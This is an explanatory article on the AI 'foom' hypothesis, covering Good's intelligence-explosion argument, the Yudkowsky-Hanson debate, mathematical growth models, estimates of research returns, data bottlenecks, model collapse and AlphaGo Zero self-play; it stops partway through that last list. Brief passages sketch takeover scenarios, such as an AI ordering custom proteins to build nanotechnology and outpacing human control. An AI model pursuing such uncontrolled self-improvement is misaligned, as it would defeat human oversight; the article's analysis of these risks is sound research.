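# The AI foom hypothesis: rapid self-improvement, and whether data, algorithms or tools drive it

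## What the foom hypothesis claims

The AI foom hypothesis is the claim that an AI able to improve AI could start a feedback loop and quickly become far more capable than humans and every other AI. The word "foom" imitates the sound of a sudden burst. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory and risks of AI, popularized the term in 2008 in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Few people on either side doubt that computers help to build better computers, but they disagree about how far this supports the hypothesis. They also disagree about whether such a loop would run on the data a system learns from, the algorithms and assumptions built into it, or the tools it uses to work and act on the world.

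### Good's argument of 1965

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument has the following steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
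4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good's last step holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his argument does not depend on the date. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay by the novelist and mathematician who popularised the term "singularity", quotes the passage containing both remarks.

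Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on step 4. This is the claim that better machines could design better machines, and it leaves open how much better and how soon. If each machine's percentage improvement over its predecessor is half the previous one (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), the improvements continue forever but level off about 21 percent above the starting point. Good's premises allow that outcome as well as an explosion.

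The definition in step 1 is also stricter than the argument requires. The argument depends only on skill at designing machines, so a system that is poor at law or poetry could start the loop if it were good enough at AI research. The Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* makes the same distinction between self-improvement and general intelligence. The loop may therefore start well before a machine beats people at everything.

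### Yudkowsky's claim of 2008

Yudkowsky added a timescale and a location to Good's argument, which had neither. On 1 December 2008, in the debate with Hanson, he predicted "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "local" he meant that the increase would happen in one AI or one project while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was. He used "FOOM" to mean an AI far smarter than anything else, able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. His example was molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, and he supposed that the AI might get its first parts by ordering custom proteins over the internet.

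Yudkowsky expected something so abrupt because of a property he called recursion. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI itself runs on such an algorithm, so it can put the better version into its own code and take up the next problem with a better memory. Farming fed more human inventors and science gave them better methods, but neither let them redesign their brains. Yudkowsky therefore refused to count human history as an earlier case of the same process. Hanson answered that one can describe almost anything as either wholly new or another example of something familiar, and that growth had opened new channels for growth before.

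### Four claims inside one word

People who predict foom make at least four claims: AI can help improve AI, the resulting loop sustains itself, it runs fast, and it runs in one place. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

Nobody seriously disputes that AI can help build better AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. But the improvement can stop, as it does in two cases Yudkowsky himself gave. An optimising compiler, which translates other programs into faster machine code, can also translate itself, but it gains speed only once, perhaps 50 percent. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, used rules of thumb to revise its own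 rules of thumb and stalled after a few rounds of improvement. In a newer experiment, described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, a system named A-Evolve-Training tried different ways of training a language model and used the results to plan its next trials. The model's scores rose modestly over four rounds, which is too few to show whether the gains would have continued.

A loop can also sustain itself for centuries without being fast. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the example of smiths who used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways that carried the materials for further railways. Human knowledge has built on itself in the same way. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would not settle into such a slow, steady pace. Once the output of a process becomes the thing that does the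 processing, he wrote, it should "either flatline or blow up", because only an improbably exact rate of diminishing returns would hold it in between. That is a claim about the returns to research, and settling it requires evidence.

A rapid rise in AI capability need not be confined to one place. Muehlhauser (2012) argued for an intelligence explosion but explicitly did not assume that early AIs would be geographically local. Companies that read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire one another's staff could all improve rapidly together. Speed does, however, make a runaway leader more likely. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a lead of a few months might not pull away from its rivals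 if the rise took two years, but if it took a week, the rise could be over before they reacted.

The foom hypothesis requires all four claims. *Intelligence explosion* is a broader term for accelerating AI progress caused by AI improving AI, whether in one system or across many. It is called a *software intelligence explosion* if better software alone produces it, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration she saw at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. This assumes that the loop of AI improving AI sustains itself. A year would still be slow by Yudkowsky's standard for foom, which is weeks or hours.

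### What companies now mean by recursive self-improvement

In 2008 Yudkowsky complained that people stretched the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to cover everything from farming onward. Some AI companies now stretch it too. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that some leading companies use it for any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others use it only for AI that does all of that work autonomously.

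Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement narrowly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". Google's Logan Kilpatrick, by contrast, said in September 2026 that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. Elon Musk said in March that each Grok model from his company xAI builds the next one, but granted that the process was not yet fully automated. RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a broad definition, under which systems need only contribute to their own improvement. It also reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Popular accounts add speed to the definition. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes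 its own successor?* (2026) explains the term as AI that "sort of builds itself leading to a rapid explosion in capabilities".

One can therefore read in the same month that recursive self-improvement has begun, that it is near, and that it has not happened, without any disagreement about the facts. The clearest example is the study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly thanks to AI, with human researchers still in control, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises it. On the broad definition that is recursive self-improvement. On Anthropic's own definition it is not. (Outsiders cannot fully check the finding: METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic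 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.)

Several writers have tried to clarify the term "recursive self-improvement" by dividing it into "weak" and "strong" forms, but they define those forms differently. Hyperdimensional calls recursion weak when a technology is an important input to better versions of itself, and strong when the technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. In the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 scheme, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents it, weak self-improvement means better performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns, and strong self-improvement means that the system gets better at improving itself.

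For foom, the useful sense of *recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI's improvements to AI make the next improvements easier or faster to find. This compounding doesn't require autonomy, since a team of people with AI assistants might, for a while, speed up with every generation of assistants. Autonomy doesn't guarantee compounding either, because an AI working unaided might design a series of successors, each barely better than the last. Autonomy matters mainly through its effect on pace, because a loop in which a person must think about every result cannot run much faster than the person thinks.

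### How an AI system is made, and where AI could step in

The systems at issue today are mostly large language models. Each is a mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Engineers choose the general form of the formula and the procedure for adjusting the weights. These choices, which count as algorithms, influence how the model generalises beyond its training examples. The assumptions they build into the model are its *inductive bias*.

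*Pretraining* comes first. The model receives text from the web, books and program code, and at each point computes the probability of every possible next piece of text. The training procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because these help it predict text. An older model can help at this stage by writing or sorting the training text, proposing a better form for the formula, or making the training program run faster.

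The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, an evaluator scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the steps of the successful attempts more probable. The evaluator may be a set of software tests, a program that checks proofs, a human rater or another model. An AI can both invent the tasks and score the attempts. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) identify the evaluator as the bottleneck that recurs everywhere. They report that training on a model's own output works where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it cannot.

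Running the finished model to get answers is called *inference*, and it ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the *scaffold* or harness, supplies instructions, memory and access to tools, and feeds the results back so that the model can take the next step. A model working in such a loop is an *agent*. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, because the scaffold is editable text and code. Chen and colleagues regard this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. They also sort improvements by how long they last. A corrected answer disappears with the session, changes to the scaffold accumulate, and changes made in training stay in the weights.

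All of this uses *compute*, the computing power of specialised chips. So does the research before a training run, since researchers try ideas on small models before they risk months of chip time on a large one. An AI can write the code for this research, run the experiments and analyse the results. According to *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), models already generate training data, evaluate checkpoints (saved versions of a half-trained model) and steer training runs. But AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to METR's conclusion as summarised by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In nearly all the published work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, a person still audits the outcome, though they point out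 that outsiders can see the leading laboratories' practices only through what those laboratories choose to publish.

### Why the driver matters

An AI could thus improve its successors through data, algorithms or tools, and a self-improvement loop would behave differently depending on which contributed most. A better algorithm is software, so once found it can spread to every machine a company owns within hours, but finding one is limited by the supply of good ideas and of compute to test them. New data about the world can't be collected before the events it records, and machine-made data helps only as far as good examples can be told from bad. A software tool may take an afternoon to write, whereas a laboratory, a robot or a chip factory takes months or years to build. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, dismisses the whole idea because of such limits.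 He told Live Science that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its training and its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Those requirements may be too strict, since better software on existing chips could allow some self-improvement, but how much depends on what drives the loop. A loop driven by algorithms could in principle be both fast and confined to one project. One that depends on new data from the world or new factories would be slower and involve more people. Hanson argued during the debate that if researchers overrate architecture, the deep design of a mind as opposed to the mass of things it knows, then a foom driven by architecture becomes less plausible.

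## When a feedback loop accelerates and when it dies out

How a self-improvement loop develops depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, whether the loop runs on data, algorithms or tools. Yudkowsky and several economists have tried to express this in equations, which are also a way to test his claim that such a loop should "either flatline or blow up".

### From f(t) to f(y)

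In the debate with Hanson, under the heading *sustained strong recursion*, Yudkowsky described recursion as a change to an equation. Suppose people improve a technology, and its level y depends only on the time t they have spent on it, so that y = f(t). Now let the technology take over the work of improving itself. Its speed of improvement then depends on how good it already is, and a naive way to capture this is to replace the equation with

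dy/dt = f(y)

where dy/dt is the speed at which y rises.

The outcome depends on f. If the technology used to improve by the same amount every year, so that f(t) = t, its speed is now proportional to its level, y, and it grows exponentially. If it used to double at regular intervals, as computer chips did, then y, starting at 1, reaches infinity within one of the old doubling times. If progress used to slow down, with f(t) = √t, then y now grows with the square of time, which is faster than before but not explosive. If f levels off, the speed stays below a fixed ceiling however large y becomes. Yudkowsky accepted that last possibility. He wrote that most AIs would not take off, and that a process folded in on itself could "bottleneck for a billion years" if its output was flat or bounded.

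He also used this to explain why the self-optimising compiler gains speed only once. The faster compiler still produces the same code, so compiling itself a second time yields an identical program.

Hanson replied that it was an open question which AIs would follow the new equation. He also objected that, under the definition, an equation either has the recursion or lacks it, so it made no sense for Yudkowsky to call something "not recursive enough".

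### The multiplication factor k

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) takes a measure of a feedback loop's strength from nuclear physics. In an atomic pile, a stack of uranium and graphite bricks, a neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. The factor k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The number of neutrons grows from generation to generation if k is above 1 and shrinks if k is below 1. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod from the first such pile until k reached 1.0006. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes, and it had increased about 16,000-fold when the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

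With k at 0.9994, the reaction would have died out, but each neutron fed into the pile would still have led to about 1,700 neutrons in all before the chain ended. A feedback loop just below the threshold can therefore multiply its input many times over before it stops, so a period of large gains doesn't prove that a loop sustains itself.

Speed depends on the delay between generations as well as on k, so foom requires both a short delay and a k above 1. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without them k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as the late neutrons arrived. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster than it did. Yudkowsky applied the same distinction to AI. An AI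 that can rewrite its software or acquire existing computers can reinvest its gains at once, while one that needs new chip factories has to wait for them.

Yudkowsky wasn't arguing that minds behave like uranium. He used k to set out three positions:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Most hard problems demand exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so an amount of work w yields a gain of only log w. If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is to base 10, the gain is 3. Reinvesting it gives log 1,003, or about 3.001, and later rounds add almost nothing.
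- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes much of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would double every month to every year.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short delays).** This is foom, and Yudkowsky's own view. He supported it partly with hominid evolution, which in his reading did not need exponentially more selection for each gain in intelligence.

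### Is there anything between a flatline and an explosion?

Yudkowsky's 2008 claim left almost no room for steady growth between dying out and accelerating sharply. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later summary, describes the likelihood of anything that looks like human-scale progress as "unbelievably low". Yet the world economy reinvests its output in itself and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Yudkowsky's answer was that people cannot reinvest in their own brains. When a commenter suggested that negative feedback might keep an AI's growth in between, he asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns. He himself suggested bureaucracy, which expands in good times and holds the economy back, but he did not expect an AI to have that problem.

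The mathematics only partly supports him. A common model of self-improvement is dA/dt = c·A^p, where A is the AI's ability and c is a constant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works through the cases. If p is above 1, A goes to infinity at a finite date. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, which economists call a knife-edge case because it occurs only at that exact value. But across the whole range of p between 0 and 1, A rises without limit and without exploding, faster than a straight line and slower than an exponential. At p = ½, for example, the AI eventually becomes about four times as capable whenever the elapsed time doubles.

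Growth can also be faster than any exponential yet finite at every date, but only in a narrow range of cases, such as dA/dt = A·log A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number. It also notes that a little duplicated work, or ideas that get a little harder to find, could easily push growth out of this range.

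Yudkowsky was right that a feedback loop is unlikely to grow at a constant percentage rate. But a falling rate leads to a flatline only if it falls quickly, and we need a model of research to estimate how quickly it might fall.

### The research model

The usual model adapts a 1995 theory of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that when S doubles the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let E be research effort, such as the number of researchers. Then

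growth rate of S = a · E^λ · S^(−β)

Here, a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 percent. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of S slows progress by 29 percent.

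While people do the research, E grows as companies hire. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of S settles at r times that rate, where r = λ/β is the *returns to research*. It settles there because progress slows when software gets ahead and the remaining ideas are harder, and speeds up when software lags behind the growing workforce. Human research can therefore advance steadily for decades at any value of r, without the improbable coincidence Yudkowsky had in mind.

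The steadiness disappears once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. A doubling of S then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so E rises in step with S and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = a · S^(λ−β)

(with a new constant a). Progress now accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1, and slows if r is below 1. This is the best argument for Yudkowsky's claim, since closing the loop removes what kept human progress steady.

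Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. With the same λ and β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 percent longer than the last. The totals below assume that the first doubling takes one month.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 doublings (8-fold) | 2.8 months | 3 months | 3.3 months |
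| First 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.5 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| First 20 doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) | 11 months | 20 months | 64 months |

After three doublings, an observer could hardly tell the cases apart. Even the slowing case brings a thousandfold gain in less than a year and a half. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on r, but how sharply it does so also depends on λ. With r still at 1.2 but no duplicated work (λ = 1), each doubling would take 11 percent less time than the one before, instead of 7 percent.

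### What the model's singularity means

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into about 15 months. S then becomes infinite, at a point mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach one. The model predicts that progress will keep accelerating, perhaps across many orders of magnitude, until something outside the model slows it, which must happen by the date of the singularity. Progress before then is smooth, with no sudden jump.

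World population shows the risk of extrapolating from such curves. Thorstad (2024) recounts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that it rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and that in a well-known 1960 model it would reach infinity by 2026 if the pattern continued. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

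The equation also leaves out the time each pass through the loop takes. If every new AI needs at least a month of training before it can work on its successor, at most twelve generations fit into a year, and S is still finite at the end of it, however large each improvement was. A true singularity requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero. If it does, even improvements of a fixed size can accumulate without limit before a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that singular growth is harder to achieve than the economic models suggest, and that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when the generation time could shrink no further.

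### How Eth and Davidson estimate r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an influential estimate of r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An improvement in AI's capabilities counts as a doubling if it raises AI's output of mental work as much as doubling its efficiency would.

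They illustrate the threshold with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the example becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, because the number of AIs writing them doubles.

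They could estimate r before AI did the research because historical data existed for both human effort and software efficiency. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and that measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
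| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to frontier AI, and its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for the last field is their own and much rougher. They divided a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Gains also varied widely around that median, and close to half of the families of algorithms barely improved on large problems.

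They then adjust their estimate of r upwards. Better scaffolds and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities not counted in efficiency figures might double it again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They lower this range to roughly 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because growing computing power may have caused much of the past progress.

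That final range spans the threshold and depends heavily on judgement. The two upward adjustments are guesses about what the data leave out. The image-recognition figure measures the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one. A count of researchers ignores changes in their ability. Also, r cannot stay above 1 forever, because it must fall to zero at the physical limit of what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above the first AI able to automate AI research, and they conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely".

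They also reply to the point about training time. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a system ten times larger. Repeating this would shorten the generation time towards zero, though they concede that r might not stay above 1 in the process.

Growth might stay steady even in a closed loop if people enforced it. Eth and Davidson compare this to the Covid pandemic, when governments tightened restrictions as cases rose and relaxed them as cases fell. If people slowed AI down whenever progress seemed too fast and removed the barriers when it seemed too slow, growth could stay near the boundary between accelerating and dying out. This is a form of negative feedback, which Yudkowsky had asked for in 2008, but it works only while people can still control the pace.

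### Capability and efficiency

A model with a single S treats doubling the number of AI researchers as equivalent to making them better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says such a model describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

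His own model, published in October 2026, therefore splits progress into *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. These terms differ slightly from everyday use, because an AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient rather than more capable.

Efficiency gains alone can raise research capacity only so far, because some tasks can be done only by people. The limit depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If AI can do nine tenths of the tasks, and extra work on those cannot make up at all for a shortage on the rest, unlimited AI labour raises total research capacity only tenfold. At the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses as his baseline, it raises capacity about 370-fold. In both cases, the limit rises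 only if AI gains new capabilities.

Gains in capability alone can't sustain an explosion either, but for a different reason. Even if AI learned every task, without efficiency gains a fixed stock of chips would supply a fixed amount of AI labour, spread more thinly over more tasks. Ideas would keep getting harder to find while the workforce stayed the same size, so growth would fade. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

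Tadepalli combines four estimates and finds that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The resulting return is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

To measure capability, he starts with METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. To estimate how much research work longer horizons automate, he assumes a particular distribution of working hours across short and long tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. These figures give a return of 3.45.

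All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of them from plausible ranges. In 49 percent of the draws, both returns exceeded 1. In 37 percent only the capability return did, in 7 percent only the efficiency return did, and in 7 percent neither did. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

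He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the draws. The growth of research staff is hard to measure, but both returns are calculated by dividing by it, so an error in it cannot change which is lower. If he is right, an explosion depends less on how soon AI learns the remaining research tasks than on how fast it gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance.

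The evidence on that is poor. One of the four estimates puts efficiency progress at under a tenth of the rate the others give, because it counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of computing. Used alone, it would put the efficiency return at about 0.1. The capability figure is also uncertain, because the distribution behind it is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli fits it to all tasks longer than one hour, the return drops to about 1.4, only slightly above the model's efficiency return. The model also omits the compute needed for experiments, and AI never fully automates research in it. It treats an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency, though some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion.

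### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any such loop could keep accelerating for long. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding labour and capital as the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad adds that having an AI do the research doesn't help, because the remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make.

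Eth and Davidson do not mention him, but their model provides an answer, since it already includes his diminishing returns as β. The number of anglers in the pond stays the same, whereas in a self-improvement loop every catch adds more anglers. The loop accelerates if their number grows faster than the fish get scarce. In his own example, Moore's law, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, which gives an r of about 5. Returns can therefore be far above the threshold even while research productivity falls. These returns could not have made chip progress explode, however, because people still had to build the factories.

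The reply does not refute Thorstad's claim about the long run. He grants that a young field can have constant or even increasing returns, but he disputes the assumption that they last while AI improves by many orders of magnitude, because even a slow decline adds up over so many cycles. He makes this point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who defended the intelligence explosion by arguing that a small difference in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The historical estimates of r have the same weakness, since they describe returns on past software, not on software far beyond human level.

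Thorstad also questions whether more efficient software would make AI proportionally more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario rests on the same pattern. The objection applies only partly to the research model, because doubling efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers, whether or not each becomes more intelligent. But then the model shows only that the amount of AI labour could explode. In the slowing case above, with r at 0.8, efficiency still rises a thousandfold in 17 months. If intelligence rose in proportion, it would reach the two to three orders of magnitude above the human level that some advocates of the singularity take as their minimum. If Thorstad is right, the gain in intelligence would be closer to ten equal steps, one for each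 doubling of efficiency.

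## Training data as the driver

Growth models track how fast AI software improves but not where the improvement comes from. When a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the compute, the cause may be a better algorithm or better training examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that better data may explain a large share of the measured gains, even though its author expects an explosion. If it does, a self-improvement loop needs a steady supply of better data as well as better ideas.

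The argument for data as the driver is that a neural network's weights are random before training, so what the finished network knows comes from its training examples, apart from whatever its designers built in. A successor that knows more needs examples that contain more, and collecting them takes time and often the cooperation of other people. Self-improvement would therefore be slow and would involve much of the economy. Hanson similarly thought that the power of a mind lies mostly in its content, the many facts, routines and strategies it holds. After an advance in computer Go, he argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that most innovation comes from detailed practice and most of its value from many small gains.

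Whether this argument holds depends on where the data come from, since some sources run out and others don't.

### Human text

Developers pretrain today's leading language models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. This text includes the results of centuries of experiments, which a model can learn without repeating the experiments.

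*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that the supply of high-quality human writing has not kept up with demand, which pushes developers towards machine-generated text. Forethought says the shortage already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs, but that overall AI progress kept its pace in 2025 because of new techniques such as reinforcement learning.

Text also leaves out whatever people don't write down. Forethought therefore separates the *quantity* of data from its *quality* (how well the examples show a skill) and its *coverage* (which skills they show). For example, a collection of finished financial spreadsheets may contain no record of how an analyst built one, and adding more finished spreadsheets would not supply that information.

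### Expert demonstrations

AI companies pay experts to produce training data that the web lacks. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and the data company Scale AI has moved from anonymous online workers to people with professional credentials. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute.

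Expert demonstrations can show a model the steps of a task and some of the judgement behind them, but the supply of experts is limited. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice tasks for several leading AI companies, told the publication Transformer that he needs specialists in attacking AI systems and that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world". He warned that people who try to produce such data too quickly will "just produce slop".

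Training a model to imitate people also does little to make it better than they are. It can combine the skills of many experts, but if the best of them makes a certain mistake, its training examples will contain that mistake.

### Machine-made data and model collapse

A model can also write training examples itself, cheaply and in any quantity. Companies routinely train small models on the output of large ones. This helps the small models catch up, but it doesn't show how the largest model could improve. The largest model computes its text from its weights and some random numbers, so the text contains no new observations of the world.

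Repeatedly training models on machine-made data can cause *model collapse*, a decline in performance from one generation to the next. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when every generation after the first trains only on such data.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts the simplest example, from Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the concept of model collapse. Someone fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from that curve, fits another curve to the new data, and so on. The curve narrows until it shrinks to a single point. With 100 data points per generation, the points lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the standard fit makes the variance (the square of the spread) about 1 percent too small on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is about 37 percent of the original,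 and after 500 it is below 1 percent. In a language model, the loss would show up as missing rare facts and unusual ways of writing.

A developer can avoid model collapse by keeping the human data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes work in which each generation trains on the original data plus everything that earlier models produced. The models no longer collapse, but they can still end up worse than a model trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a contrary result by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which collapse persists even when the training set mixes real and machine-made data.

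Part of this disagreement is about the word "collapse". *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for any model that performs significantly worse than it would have if trained on the same amount of natural data. That definition includes models that are stable but mediocre, which a definition based on steady decline would exclude.

Foom requires each model to be better than the last, so avoiding collapse isn't enough. One way to improve the next model is to filter the training data that the current one produces. A model can write thousands of mathematics problems with solutions, and a checking program can discard the wrong ones. The new information comes from the checker. Transformer reports that this has worked fairly well so far in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Another way is to let the model think for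 a long time about each problem, then train its successor to give the improved answer at once. This adds no outside information, but the successor benefits from the computing already done.

### Self-play and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is the best-known system to have improved in this way. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, had learned partly from expert games and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a loop with the following steps.

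1. A neural network looks at the board, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. At the start its weights are random, so it plays at random.
2. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network alone.
3. The program plays the game to the end, and the rules determine the winner.
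4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match those from the search and its estimates match the actual winner.
5. The improved network guides the next search, which finds better moves still. A new version takes over only if it wins more than 55 percent of its games in a 400-game match against the current best.

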